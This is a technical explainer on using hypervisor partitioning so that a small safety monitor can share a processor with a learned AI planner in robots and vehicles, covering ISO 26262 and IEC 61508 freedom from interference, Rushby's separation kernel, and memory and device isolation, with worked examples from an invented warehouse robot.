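# Hypervisor partitioning and freedom from interference for safety monitors that share a processor with AI software

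## A safety monitor and a learned planner on one processor

Hypervisor partitioning divides one computer among several pieces of software so that a fault in one does not disturb the others. Aircraft makers have long used similar methods to run several flight functions on a shared computer. Builders of robots and automated vehicles now face a harder case, in which a small safety program shares a chip with a large AI program whose behaviour nobody can fully predict.

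The AI program, called the *learned planner*, uses trained neural networks to decide how the machine should move. It takes in camera images, laser scans and the machine's position, and many times a second it outputs a path, or a speed and a steering angle. Because its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules an engineer wrote, engineers cannot check it line by line against a specification, so no safety claim depends on its being correct.

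The safety claim rests on the *safety monitor*, a much smaller program that watches the machine's state and limits or overrides the planner's commands. A typical monitor compares the distance to the nearest obstacle with the distance *d* that the machine needs in order to stop:

*d* = *v* · *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

Here *v* is the speed, *a* is the deceleration under braking, and *t* is the time between the obstacle coming into view and the brakes engaging. If the obstacle is nearer than *d*, the monitor brakes regardless of the planner's command. Engineers can review and test a program this small thoroughly. The monitor works only if its numbers are right, so no other software may overwrite its memory. It must also finish on time, because any delay increases *t* and therefore *d*. A planner on the same processor could overwrite the monitor's memory or delay it.

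### Why makers give up the second computer

Engineers used to run the safety controller on a separate computer. With its own processor, memory and power supply, the controller keeps working when the planner's computer crashes, and engineers can make the case for its safety while saying almost nothing about the planner.

Makers usually give up separate processors to reduce the size, weight, power and cost of hardware, according to *Virtualizing Mixed-Criticality Systems*, a survey of industrial practice by Cinque, Cotroneo and colleagues (2021). In cars, the number of computers had also become a problem. Mauser, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mixed-Criticality Software Architectures for Centralized HPC Platforms in Software-Defined Vehicles*, describe vehicles with over 100 electronic control units, whose data buses and computing power were reaching their limits. Car makers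 are now moving those functions into a few powerful central computers, partly because the small microcontrollers in the old units cannot run AI algorithms.

Robot makers have a further reason to share a processor, since several functions need the same sensors. According to HotHardware's *Qualcomm Unveils Dragonwing IQ10* (2026), most teams have had to combine separate computers, bridging hardware and custom sensor boards, which adds delay and expense. The chip maker Qualcomm (2026) offers a robot computer that takes in up to 12 cameras, as well as laser and motion sensors, without bridging components. It argues that this keeps the data streams aligned, shortens the delay between sensing and processing, and lowers cost. For the cheaper end of the market, Qualcomm (2026) introduced two chips in September that combine four Linux-capable cores with a small real-time microcontroller, which it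 says saves parts and board space. Qualcomm is selling these products and gives no figures to support its arguments, though they agree with what the two academic surveys found.

Some designs still use two chips. The Arduino VENTUNO Q, a robotics board from August 2026, pairs a Qualcomm AI processor with a separate real-time microcontroller from another manufacturer, according to WebWire's *Arduino VENTUNO Q is Here*. A second chip remains a practical choice, and designers have to justify any shared-processor design against it.

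### What two programs on one chip share

These processors are *systems on a chip*, single pieces of silicon that hold several cores, a graphics processor, connections to sensors and motors, and often an accelerator for neural networks. A *core* carries out one stream of instructions at a time. A monitor with its own core never has to wait for the planner to finish using it. But all the cores fetch data from the same main memory over largely the same paths, so the planner's memory traffic can still delay the monitor.

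A camera interface, a network adapter or a graphics processor can copy data in and out of memory by itself while the cores do other work, which is called *direct memory access*. It is fast, and a graphics processor would be of little use for neural networks without it. But a device set up with a wrong address can overwrite another program's memory, and the protection that applies to the cores will not stop it.

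That protection depends on *privilege levels*. An application runs at the lowest level and can access only the memory that the operating system, one level up, has granted it. Processors built for virtualization add a level above the operating system, and software at that level can confine a whole operating system much as the operating system confines an application. When code attempts an operation reserved for a higher level, the hardware blocks it and transfers control to software at a higher level.

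Most learned planners run on Linux, which is designed for good average performance over many tasks. A safety monitor needs a *real-time operating system*, which is designed to keep the longest time a task will wait within a known limit, because finishing early most of the time does not make up for finishing late when the monitor's response is needed. A designer who wants to run the planner and the monitor on one chip therefore needs to run two operating systems side by side.

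A *hypervisor* makes that possible by running several operating systems on one computer, each in its own virtual machine. A type 1 hypervisor runs directly on the hardware. A type 2 hypervisor runs on top of an ordinary operating system, and if that system crashes, so does everything running on it. Mauser and colleagues found that researchers credit type 1 with stronger separation for this reason. Products do not always fit neatly into one type. QNX (2026), a maker of real-time operating systems owned by BlackBerry, says its current safety hypervisor combines the direct hardware access of type 1 with the flexibility of type 2.

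Dynamic hypervisors allocate cores and memory as needed, while static ones fix the shares in advance. Cinque and colleagues report that safety-critical projects often choose static designs because these are smaller, easier to test and certify, and less prone to failures from misconfiguration.

A *partition* is a fixed share of memory, processor time and devices in which one body of software runs. The learned planner runs in the *AI partition* and the monitor runs in the *safety partition*. The *partitioning layer* consists of the hypervisor, its configuration and the hardware protection it controls. The argument for sharing a chip depends entirely on this layer.

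### Levels of safety integrity

Safety standards grade a function by how much safety depends on it. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. For a function in continuous use, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ at SIL 1 and from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ at SIL 4. Software does not wear out, so its level instead determines how rigorously it must be specified, designed, reviewed and tested. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, has automotive safety integrity levels from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. Engineers derive the level from how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. Below ASIL A is QM, for "quality management", where ordinary good practice is enough. There is no official conversion between the two scales.

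A chip that runs software of different safety levels is a *mixed-criticality* system. The planner's level would typically be at or near the bottom of the scale, and the monitor's well above it. Unless the developer can show that the planner cannot disturb the monitor (the property that ISO 26262 calls *freedom from interference*), the planner and all of Linux beneath it would have to meet the monitor's level. No one knows how to do that for a large neural network at a bearable cost, so the shared chip is affordable only if partitioning really does separate the two.

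### Where the separation kernel came from

The idea of using software in place of separate computers predates all of these products and came from military security. Around 1980, designers of computers for classified information relied on a security kernel, a core piece of software that enforced one secrecy rule on everything else. In practice the rule needed exceptions. A printing program, for example, had to read files at every level of classification and then delete them, which the rule forbade. Designers exempted the program, but then had to prove that it was safe too.

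*Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) starts from a design in which each function runs in its own box, with only a few known wires between the boxes. Physical separation provides most of the security, and only a few small components need close inspection. Because one processor is usually cheaper than many boxes, the paper proposes a small kernel that recreates this arrangement on a single machine, giving each component an environment indistinguishable from its own box. Rushby called this a *separation kernel*. It resembles a hypervisor, but its virtual machines need not copy the real hardware, and it must provide the permitted channels between them.

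One of Rushby's examples is much like a planner and its monitor. An encryption device sits between a computer and a network, and the software on the secret side is too large and complex to verify. Some of its traffic has to bypass the encryption, so his design places a small "censor" in the bypass to check that everything passing through has the form of a legitimate message. The large program stays untrusted, and safety depends on the censor and on there being no other route around the encryption.

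Rushby also gave a test for the kernel. Take two partitions, RED and BLACK, and let *X* be the state of the whole machine. Write RED(*X*) for the state of the private machine that the RED software appears to have, and BLACK(*X*) likewise. Whenever the real machine carries out an operation *op* for RED, two equations must hold:

RED(*op*(*X*)) = *op*′(RED(*X*))

BLACK(*op*(*X*)) = BLACK(*X*)

In the first condition, *op*′ is some operation of RED's private machine, so RED's view of the system changes only as it would on a computer of its own. Under the second condition, BLACK's view does not change. Four more conditions apply the same requirement to input and output devices and to the choice of the next operation.

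The equations describe states but not time. A machine could satisfy every one of them and still let RED run for an hour while BLACK waited. Rushby's working example was a kernel at Britain's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment that took up about 5,000 words of memory. It allowed such delays because each partition kept the processor until it gave it up voluntarily. Rushby considered this acceptable for security in a single-purpose machine, but noted that it affected reliability. The kernel also banned direct memory access. A robot's designer can accept neither simplification, because the monitor has to run to protect anyone and the planner needs its graphics processor, which relies on direct memory access.

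Rushby (1984), in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, extended the separation of domains to embedded computers. Avionics supplied much of what the military work had left out about timing. ARINC 653, the aviation standard for partitioned operating systems, gives each partition fixed time windows in a repeating schedule, whether or not the others have finished. Cinque and colleagues find that IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 also advise fixed time slots in a cycle, and those standards brought the practice to factories and cars. One of the vehicle designs reviewed by Mauser and colleagues runs safety tasks and system monitoring on a real-time operating system, with Linux beside it for the heavy computation.

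### The trend in 2026

In August 2026 the Chinese driving-software company Momenta (2026) announced an automated-driving platform that combines its own software, the X7 chip from XHEART and QNX's safety-certified operating system. Momenta gave the platform's rating as ASIL D, and Monika (2026), in *Momenta, XHEART, QNX partner on safety-certified physical AI driving platform*, named the certifier as TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. The announcement shows that AI driving software running on one automotive chip, over a certified operating system, is now a product for series production. Momenta does not explain how the parts are kept apart, and mentions no hypervisor, partitions or separate monitor.

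Qualcomm's *From prototype to production* (2026) describes a clearer example of partitioning, a trade-show demonstration of its industrial controllers. One chip ran motor control under a real-time version of Linux and an operator's display under Windows in a virtual machine. This is evidence that control and general-purpose software can share a processor through virtualization. Neither program was a safety function, so the demonstration doesn't establish whether one would keep working if the other failed.

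Qualcomm sells the Dragonwing IQ10 for mobile and humanoid robots. It has 18 cores, an AI accelerator and a "safety island" that Qualcomm rates at up to SIL 3. A safety island is a small, separate processor on the same chip, somewhere between a partition and a second chip. Electronic Design's *Qualcomm Unveils Dragonwing for Industrial and Enterprise Apps* likens the one in this product family to a microcontroller. The specification shows that Qualcomm expects customers to put safety functions and AI on one chip, but a robot's builder must still demonstrate the level that the finished robot reaches.

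In March, QNX released a new safety hypervisor for cars, robots and medical devices. The company claims that faults in any guest system, even a compromised one, cannot affect the underlying operating system or other critical operations. This was the year's strongest claim for partitioning. It comes close to Rushby's standard that each partition should be indistinguishable from a private machine, but on chips far more complicated than the ones he considered.

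### An invented warehouse robot

A concrete case helps in judging such claims. The following robot is invented, and so are its numbers.

A mobile robot carries goods through a warehouse at 1.5 m/s, among people. All its software runs on one system on a chip, under a type 1 hypervisor. The safety partition has one core and a real-time operating system. Its monitor receives a laser scan every 10 ms, needs 4 ms to process it when nothing else is running on the chip, and must finish before the next scan arrives. The AI partition has the remaining cores and the graphics processor, and runs the learned planner on Linux.

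The monitor therefore has 6 ms to spare in every cycle, and shared hardware could slow it by a factor of up to 2.5 before it missed a deadline. The robot travels 15 mm in 10 ms. If a person steps out just after one scan, the next scan comes almost 10 ms later, and the monitor may take up to 10 ms more to reach its result, so the robot travels at most 30 mm before the monitor can trigger a stop. One missed scan adds 15 mm, which a sensible safety margin would cover. If the monitor stalls for a full second, the robot travels 1.5 m with only the planner controlling it.

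## What freedom from interference means, and how it differs from independence

The warehouse robot's monitor could stop working because the planner floods the memory with traffic, or because the supply voltage to the whole chip drops. Either way, the robot moves without a working monitor, but ISO 26262 classes the two events differently. A hypervisor can limit the planner's memory traffic, but it can't prevent or correct a drop in supply voltage.

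### The ISO 26262 definitions

ISO 26262 applies its definitions to *elements*, which can be whole systems, chips or single programs. An element fails when it no longer performs its function as required. *ISO 26262 independence and related terms*, an explanation by the certification company exida, gives the example of a program that is still running but has failed because an arithmetic overflow made it output a wrong vehicle speed.

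In a *cascading failure*, the failure of one element causes another to fail. In a *common-cause failure*, a single event or root cause directly makes two or more elements fail. Both definitions come from the vocabulary volume of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018). The standard's first edition counted a failure as cascading only if it stayed within one "item", roughly one function of the vehicle. The 2018 edition also includes failures that spread from one item to another, which matters when a central computer hosts many functions.

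Cascading and common-cause failures together make up the *dependent failures*. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, part of the manual for a safety-analysis tool, defines these through probability. Two failures *A* and *B* are independent if

P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) · P(*B*)

and dependent if the equation does not hold.

*Freedom from interference* means that no failure can cascade from one element to another and violate a safety requirement. *Independence* is stricter, because it rules out all dependent failures that could violate one. For example, two programs on one chip can be free from interference and still fail together if the chip loses power.

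Neither freedom from interference nor independence rules out every failure that spreads between elements. exida notes that elements can have freedom from interference even when one makes the other fail, as long as this violates no safety requirement. exida also warns that "interference" alone has a narrower meaning in ISO 26262, covering only cascading failures from an element with a lower ASIL, or none, to one with a higher ASIL. Only the planner's effect on the monitor threatens the safety claim, so a monitor that crashes the planner is just a nuisance.

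Some invented numbers give an idea of what dependence costs. Suppose the planner issues a dangerous command once in 100 hours, and the chance that the monitor is out of action at any given moment is 10⁻⁵. If the failures are independent, a dangerous command gets past the monitor 10⁻² × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷ times per hour. Now suppose that one in a thousand of the faults behind those commands also disables the monitor. The rate becomes

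10⁻² × (10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁵ per hour

which is about a hundred times worse. Improving the monitor would now achieve almost nothing, because nearly all the risk comes from the faults that cross over. The separation has to be more reliable than the monitor it protects. A common cause adds a term of its own. If a power fault once in a million hours leaves the robot moving with no monitor, it adds 10⁻⁶ per hour, however good the two programs are.

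### The coexistence rule

Under the *coexistence rule*, ISO 26262 allows software with different ASILs to share a computer. AUTOSAR (2024), a partnership that develops a common software architecture for cars, summarizes the rule as requiring developers either to build all the software to the highest ASIL present or to ensure that the lower-rated software cannot interfere with the higher-rated software.

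According to *Freedom From Memory Interference*, a white paper from the automotive software tool maker TASKING, a developer who wants to keep a component at a lower ASIL needs evidence of non-interference for every safety requirement on the shared element. Without that evidence, the component inherits the highest ASIL among the components it might disturb. TASKING gives the example of a car controller with 150 software components, of which 14 are safety-relevant at ASIL B. Unless its developers can show freedom from interference, they must build the other 136 to ASIL B as well.

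Developers who rely on partitioning take on further duties. They must build the partitioning software to at least the highest ASIL of the partitions it separates, keep shared resources from becoming a route for interference, and test the partitioning during integration. At ASIL D, they also need dedicated hardware support or something equivalent. TASKING notes that the tests are hard to judge, because the requirements are often negative: one partition shall *not* be able to modify another's memory. A test can find a way in, but no number of passed tests establishes that there is none. (TASKING sells a tool that searches for such faults before release, so it has an interest in the point, but the point is sound.)

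A learned planner cannot realistically meet the monitor's level, and the assessors' guide to IEC 61508 software by CASS (2023) helps explain why. Assessors look for safety requirements that are precise, unambiguous and individually testable, and at every phase they should be able to trace code back to the requirement it serves. The guide also tells developers to keep the safety-related parts as simple as practicable, and at SIL 4 it highly recommends formal methods, which specify the software mathematically.

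Such an assessor cannot trace a trained neural network back to a full specification, because it has none, and no particular group of its millions or billions of learned numbers implements "do not drive into a person". Retraining adds another problem, because CASS expects developers to analyze the impact of each change before making it, and one round of training can alter every number in the network.

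IEC 61508 does allow two other ways to qualify existing software that was not developed to the standard. Developers can present a record of satisfactory use, or an assessor can examine the non-compliant development process. Linux might have some chance of qualifying, given its long history. A planner that its maker keeps retraining never builds up much of a record for any one version, and an assessor of its development would face the same lack of a specification, so the remaining option is to show freedom from interference.

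ISO 26262 requires independence, the stricter property, when a maker splits a safety requirement between redundant elements and builds each to a lower ASIL, which the standard calls *ASIL decomposition*. If the maker assigns the whole safety requirement to the monitor and does not rely on the planner to meet it, there is no decomposition, and the coexistence rule requires only freedom from interference. The monitor still needs power to work, but the standard covers the power supply elsewhere, in its requirements for hardware and for the analysis of dependent failures. A supplier's claim of "freedom from interference" therefore does not cover the power supply.

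### The same requirement in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 has nearly the same rule. According to CASS, if the same software carries out both safety and non-safety functions, developers must treat all of it as safety-related unless the design demonstrates "adequate independence" between the functions. If the safety functions have different SILs, all of the software must meet the highest one, with the same exception. For programs on one computer, IEC 61508 uses *independence* to mean something close to what ISO 26262 calls freedom from interference.

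*Freedom from Interference* (2023), in which the chip maker Texas Instruments recommends a certified separation kernel, describes the requirement as independence of execution. Programs on one computer must not disturb each other's execution in a way that could cause a dangerous failure, and the developer must demonstrate this in both space and time. *Spatial isolation* means one partition cannot change another's memory, registers or devices. *Temporal isolation* means one partition cannot delay another beyond a known bound.

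CASS applies the requirement to every resource that the safety and non-safety software share. The guide lists memory, processor time, input and output, and the data structures that an operating system sets aside in advance. For example, if an operating system has room for 64 timers and the planner takes them all, the monitor cannot get one, even though its memory and share of the processor are unaffected. CASS accepts either complete independence or evidence that the design controls any violation. Braking a robot whenever its monitor runs late would be one such control.

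IEC 61508 is less helpful on how to achieve this. The software volume of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) has an annex on non-interference between programs on a single computer, but the annex is "informative", meaning it is not binding. The measures it recommends also suit older hardware better. In *Development and Certification of Dependable Mixed-Criticality Embedded Systems*, Larrucea Ortube (2017) drew up safety cases for a hypervisor and a multi-core chip, and a certification body assessed them. Larrucea Ortube concluded that most of the standard's measures assume a single core, whereas programs on a multi-core chip can access the same memory at once. Following the recommended techniques on a robot's multi-core chip is therefore not enough by itself to show that programs won't disrupt each other's timing.

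### Aviation and Rushby's yardstick

Aviation engineers use the term *robust partitioning* for separation that holds regardless of what the software in other partitions does. Under DO-178C, the aviation guidance for software, a partitioned component must not contaminate another's code, data storage or input and output. Compliance with ARINC 653, the standard behind the fixed time windows, does not assure robust partitioning. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools for avionics, quotes this warning from the standard itself. ARINC 653 mainly makes software portable between partitioned systems, and the builder must still prove that the partitions hold.

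*Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999) gives a clear account of what partitioning should achieve. Rushby wrote the report for the US aviation authorities when aircraft makers were considering moving functions such as the autopilot from separate computers to shared ones. Its "Gold Standard" is that a partitioned system should contain faults as effectively as an idealized system in which each partition has its own processor and devices, and all communication between partitions runs over dedicated lines.

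The idealized system is easy to picture but hard to test against, because it does not exist. Engineers at the avionics company Rockwell Collins suggested an alternative criterion, that software in other partitions must not affect the behaviour or performance of software in a given partition. Rushby adopted it alongside the original. It resembles his 1981 condition that BLACK's view of the machine stays the same when RED acts, but the word "performance" adds timing, which his equations left out.

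With the alternative, a developer can test and certify the monitor on the real chip while the AI partition is empty. If the partitioning is good, the results still hold after the planner is installed and each time its maker retrains it. Texas Instruments also advertises that makers can update uncertified applications without recertifying the device. But partitions usually exchange data, and a monitor that receives a message is not "unaffected" by its sender. Rushby acknowledged that the alternative needs an exception for intended communication, which he had not worked out.

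Rushby's *Partitioning and Protection Breakout Session*, a presentation to developers and regulators, describes how aviation certifiers distinguish strict from safe protection. A component is *strictly* protected from another if the other has no effect on its operation, and *safely* protected if the other has no effect on its safety properties. The alternative yardstick requires strict protection, while ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 require only safe protection. If the planner's memory traffic slows the warehouse robot's monitor from 4 ms to 9 ms, the monitor is no longer strictly protected, but it still meets its 10 ms deadline. On a chip with shared memory, safe protection is usually the most a designer can achieve.

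Rushby did not intend partitioning to protect against processor failure, since a function with its own processor would be just as exposed to it. This reasoning works for one function considered alone, but less well for a planner and its monitor, because the monitor's purpose is to act when the planner fails, and one hardware fault on a shared chip may disable both.

Rushby argued that partitioning is useful even when losing both functions on a shared processor at once would not be catastrophic, because a malfunction is often worse than a loss of function. A designer can make the brakes engage when the monitor stops responding, but that doesn't help if the monitor's data is corrupted and it keeps reporting that the way is clear.

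Rushby also recommended partitions between functions of the same safety level, which the coexistence rule does not require. Even thorough certification is better at confirming that a program does its job than that it has no side effects on other programs. For the robot, this is a reason to give the monitor its own partition, separate even from other certified software.

### Which standards apply to which machines

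Committees for particular industries build their own standards on IEC 61508.

| Machine | Main standards for safety functions | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles in series production, except mopeds | ISO 26262 | ASIL A to D |
| Industrial machinery | IEC 62061 or ISO 13849-1 | SIL, or performance levels a to e |
| Industrial robots | ISO 10218, together with the machinery standards | As for machinery |
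| Driverless warehouse trucks | ISO 3691-4, together with ISO 13849-1 | Performance levels a to e |
| Aircraft software | DO-178C | Levels A to E, with A the strictest |

IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2021), the text of IEC 62061, covers control systems for machines that people do not carry by hand while working, including groups of machines that work together. A robot maker may start from one of these machinery standards, but the standards refer designers of complex programmable components, such as a hypervisor on a system on a chip, to IEC 61508. IEC 61508's version of non-interference therefore applies to the invented warehouse robot. ISO 26262's vocabulary is still useful because it clearly separates cascading failures from common-cause failures, and because suppliers sell the same chips and hypervisors to both industries.

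Both standards are due to change. IEC has been working on a third edition of IEC 61508 to replace the 2010 edition. Since July 2024, ISO's catalogue has listed Part 9 of *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, which contains the criteria for coexistence, as due for revision. The 2018 edition of Part 9 applies until a new one appears.

The newer ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals directly with AI in road vehicles, mainly with how to make an AI component dependable enough for a safety-related task. Little of that is needed for a planner if no safety claim depends on it, and its maker still has to use ISO 26262 to separate the planner from the safety monitor.

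ISO/IEC TR 5469, from January 2024, is closer to the subject. It classifies uses of AI by how they affect safety functions. One class covers AI that has no part in a safety function but could still affect it indirectly. Another covers AI that can't have such an effect because it is segregated and its behaviour is controlled. A learned planner on a shared chip counts as segregated only if the partitioning works. As a technical report, TR 5469 offers guidance but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC plan to follow it with a technical specification, TS 22440, which would set requirements. Neither PAS 8800 nor TR 5469 exempts a planner's maker from the coexistence rule.

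### Four ways to lose the monitor

The definitions are easier to judge when applied to the warehouse robot. Assume that it brakes at 1.5 m/s² and that up to 20 ms pass before the monitor triggers a stop, and ignore any lag in the brakes. At 1.5 m/s its stopping distance is then

*d* = 1.5 × 0.02 + 1.5² / (2 × 1.5) = 0.78 m

**The planner overwrites the monitor's memory.** A stray write changes the stored deceleration from 1.5 to 15 m/s². The monitor then calculates a stopping distance of about 0.1 m, so it does not brake for a person half a metre away. It brakes too late, and the robot hits the person at about 1.4 m/s, almost full speed. This is a cascading failure, so the robot has neither freedom from interference nor independence. The monitor still meets every deadline, and a check that it is running would not detect the fault.

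Suppose the planner processes an unusually crowded scene and saturates the memory bus, which stretches the monitor's work from 4 ms to 12 ms and makes it miss its deadline. This may not count as a cascading failure under ISO 26262, because a cascading failure begins with the failure of an element, and the planner may have been working as its developers intended. IEC 61508's wording covers the case more easily, since it concerns any disturbance that could cause a dangerous failure. Under ISO 26262, the designer can address the problem by setting a limit on the planner's memory traffic. Exceeding the limit is then a failure of the planner, and the resulting delay to the monitor is a cascading failure.

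A voltage dip that stops both the planner and the monitor is a common-cause failure, because it reaches each program directly. It violates independence but not freedom from interference. The harm depends on the machine. If the robot's brakes need power to stay open, it stops, but a car at motorway speed still needs someone or something to steer it. The distinction is less clear if the planner causes the dip, for instance when a sudden load on the graphics processor draws too much current. ISO allows for this by noting that a cascading failure can be the root cause of a common-cause failure.

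**The planner sends a well-formed but false message.** Suppose the monitor gets the robot's speed from the planner, which reports 0.5 m/s when the true speed is 1.5 m/s. The message arrives on time, uncorrupted and through the permitted channel. The monitor calculates a stopping distance of about 0.09 m and brakes far too late. The planner's failure has caused the monitor to fail, so the robot lacks freedom from interference as ISO 26262 defines it, even though the hypervisor worked as specified.

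Rushby's test leads to a different result for the false message. A monitor on a separate computer, connected by a dedicated line, would have received the same wrong speed and made the same mistake. Partitioning therefore meets the Gold Standard, but this does not make the person any safer. The remedy is to design the monitor to read the wheel sensors itself, or at least to compare the planner's figure with something the planner does not control.

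### The argument in six premises

Suppliers of partitioning products want their customers to conclude that the monitor behaves as if it had its own computer. The conclusion follows if six things are true:

1. Nothing in the AI partition, including the devices it uses, can change the safety partition's memory, registers or devices.
2. The AI partition cannot delay the monitor beyond a known bound, and the monitor still meets its deadline at that bound.
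3. The monitor checks whatever it receives from the AI partition, so that a false, late or missing message cannot make it act unsafely.
4. The partitioning layer is correct, and the integrator has configured it correctly.
5. No shared event disables both sides.
6. The AI partition cannot defeat the separation on purpose.

Premises 1 to 3 cover the ways the planner could make the monitor fail, and together they amount to freedom from interference. Premise 3 requires more than a separate computer would provide, as the false speed reading shows, but without it the other five would protect a monitor that accepts any data the planner sends. Premise 4 supports the first three, because one wrong entry in the hypervisor's memory map can invalidate them all. Premise 5 adds what independence requires beyond freedom from interference.

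Even if every premise holds, partitioning can only ensure that sharing the chip adds no new danger. A monitor with a programming error, or one that relies on a laser scanner that cannot detect glass, would fail in the same way on its own computer.

Premise 6 comes from outside the definitions. ISO 26262 addresses hazards from malfunctioning behaviour, and Rushby's 1999 report is about faults in design and implementation, although his later presentation mentioned a growing interest in deliberate interaction between partitions. Intent can make a breach much more likely. Suppose a breach of the separation requires three unrelated conditions at the same moment, each with a probability of 10⁻⁴. The probability that all three occur by accident is 10⁻¹², which a safety engineer can reasonably ignore. That figure no longer applies if an attacker controls the AI partition and can bring about all three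 conditions at once.

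## Keeping memory and devices apart

Premise 1 is that the AI partition cannot change the safety partition's memory, registers or devices. The processor can enforce this in hardware against the planner's own code. Devices are harder to isolate, because many of them access memory without passing through that hardware, and because a few controls on the chip serve both partitions.

### What the standards ask for

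The software part of ISO 26262 has an annex, Annex D, with examples of how one program can interfere with another. AUTOSAR lists the four faults in it that concern memory:

- corrupted content
- one program reading or writing memory that belongs to another
- inconsistent data, for instance when a program reads a value that another is halfway through updating
- overflow or underflow of a stack, the area where a program keeps its temporary data

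Annex D is informative, so developers can use it as a checklist but do not have to. The coexistence rule is binding. It requires a result but mostly leaves the method to the developer. It comes closest to prescribing a mechanism at ASIL D, where partitioning needs hardware support or an equivalent.

IEC 61508 follows the same pattern. Its binding clause requires either independence or control of any violation of it, and the techniques are in the informative annex (listed as Annex F in the Italian edition, CEI 2011). For memory, the annex suggests hardware protection, or an operating system that runs each program in its own virtual memory with hardware enforcing the boundaries. Without hardware protection, developers can analyse the code to show that no program refers to another's data, or protect the more critical data in software. Nobody could realistically analyse Linux and all the software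 that supports a neural network this way, so a robot with a learned planner needs hardware protection.

Safety standards that regulate the development process seldom or never mention partitioning mechanisms, according to *Towards Assessing Isolation Properties in Partitioning Hypervisors* (2022). This gives developers freedom but makes an assessor's job harder. In *Separating critical software modules from non-critical software modules*, a 2013 message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin pointed out that IEC 61508 requires an analysis of non-interference and asked how anyone establishes that the analysis is good.

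Annex D mentions reading another program's memory as well as writing to it, but *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy* (2026) defines spatial isolation only in terms of changing another application's data. AUTOSAR's guidance treats protection against reading as optional for ordinary memory but necessary for device registers, because reading a register can have side effects. For example, a read from the interrupt controller can acknowledge an interrupt. If the planner's software did that by mistake, the monitor might miss the arrival of a new laser scan.

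### Following one write

Programs normally use *virtual addresses* instead of the real addresses of the memory chips. Each core's memory management unit translates virtual addresses to real ones using a *page table*, which the operating system fills in. The operating system divides memory into pages, commonly of 4,096 bytes, and records for each virtual page which page of memory the program may use and whether it may write there. If a program tries to use a page that has no entry, the core blocks the access and transfers control to the operating system.

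A hypervisor adds a second translation. The guest operating system fills in its table as if it were handing out physical memory, as Intel explains in its documentation, but the table produces *intermediate physical addresses*. The hypervisor's own table then translates these into physical addresses. *Shedding Light on Static Partitioning Hypervisors for Arm-based Mixed-Criticality Systems* (Martins and Pinto, 2023) explains that when a guest on an Arm processor tries to use a page missing from the hypervisor's table, the access *traps*, meaning the core abandons the instruction and switches to the hypervisor.

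For example, the warehouse robot's monitor might occupy physical pages 1000 to 1999 and its AI partition physical pages 5000 to 8999. These page numbers are invented and far smaller than real ones. The hypervisor gives Linux 4,000 intermediate pages, numbered 0 to 3999, and its table maps each one to the physical page numbered 5000 higher. The monitor stores the robot's braking deceleration in physical page 1300.

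| Event | Linux's table | Hypervisor's table | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner writes to its own data in virtual page 20 | 20 → 1200 | 1200 → 6200 | The write succeeds |
| The planner follows a bad pointer to virtual page 77 | No entry | Not reached | Linux takes over and normally ends the program |
| A bug in Linux points virtual page 20 to page 1300 | 20 → 1300 | 1300 → 6300 | The write damages the AI partition's own memory |
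| A bug in Linux points virtual page 20 to page 4500 | 20 → 4500 | No entry | The hypervisor takes over |
| The same bug, after an integrator has wrongly added an entry for page 4500 | 20 → 4500 | 4500 → 1300 | The write changes the monitor's deceleration |

In the third row, Linux's table contains the real number of the monitor's page, but the write still stays inside the AI partition. If the hypervisor's table is correct, no number in Linux's table can lead to the monitor's memory. The protection therefore holds even if Linux has bugs, but it depends entirely on the hypervisor's table being correct (premise 4), as the last row shows.

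Guests must not be able to access the second table, so the hypervisor keeps it in memory that it does not map for any guest. Bao, a small open-source hypervisor for embedded systems, also limits what its own code can access. *Bao* (Martins, Tavares and colleagues, 2020) describes how each core gets a private set of mappings, and only the cores that run a given virtual machine can access the data structure that controls that machine. This reduces how much of the monitor's data a hypervisor bug on one of the planner's cores can directly reach.

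When a trap occurs, Jailhouse, an open-source hypervisor first developed at Siemens, eventually stops the guest, according to *Look Mum, no VM Exits! (Almost)* (Ramsauer, Kiszka and colleagues, 2017). This protects the monitor's memory but leaves the robot without a planner, so the monitor must be designed to brake when commands stop arriving.

The second translation adds little time. In the worst case it quadruples the number of memory accesses needed to look up an address, but processors cache recent translations, and larger pages mean fewer lookups. Martins and Pinto ran a set of automotive and industrial benchmarks under four hypervisors, with one guest on the chip. Jailhouse, Bao and Xen slowed the programs by less than 1%. The fourth, based on the seL4 microkernel, did not support the larger pages and slowed some programs by up to 7%.

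Premise 1 also covers registers, the small stores inside a core that hold the values it is working on. If the monitor has its own core, the planner never runs there and cannot access them. If the two partitions take turns on one core, the hypervisor must save and restore the registers at every switch, and a mistake could corrupt the monitor's calculations. Each core also has control registers that change how it operates. On Arm processors, the hypervisor decides which of these a guest may use, and any attempt to use the others causes a trap.

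The two translations only partly protect against Annex D's four memory faults. They stop stray reads and writes from the planner's cores and keep a stack in the AI partition from growing into the monitor's memory. They cannot stop the monitor's own stack from overflowing inside the safety partition, so the monitor's developers have to rule that out by analysis and testing. Data can also become inconsistent wherever the two partitions share memory to exchange messages. Both tables allow those accesses by design, so the message format has to guard against half-finished updates.

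### Devices that bypass the page tables

AUTOSAR warns that on some chips the memory protection unit, a simpler counterpart to the memory management unit, is part of the core and controls only that core's accesses. It does not restrict other cores or direct memory access by devices. The page tables described above have the same limitation.

Linux sets aside page 1300 for the robot camera's next image and passes that number to the camera interface. The hypervisor's table maps Linux's page 1300 to physical page 6300, but the camera interface does not use that table. It writes the image to physical page 1300 and overwrites the monitor's deceleration value, even though neither Linux nor the planner has made a mistake.

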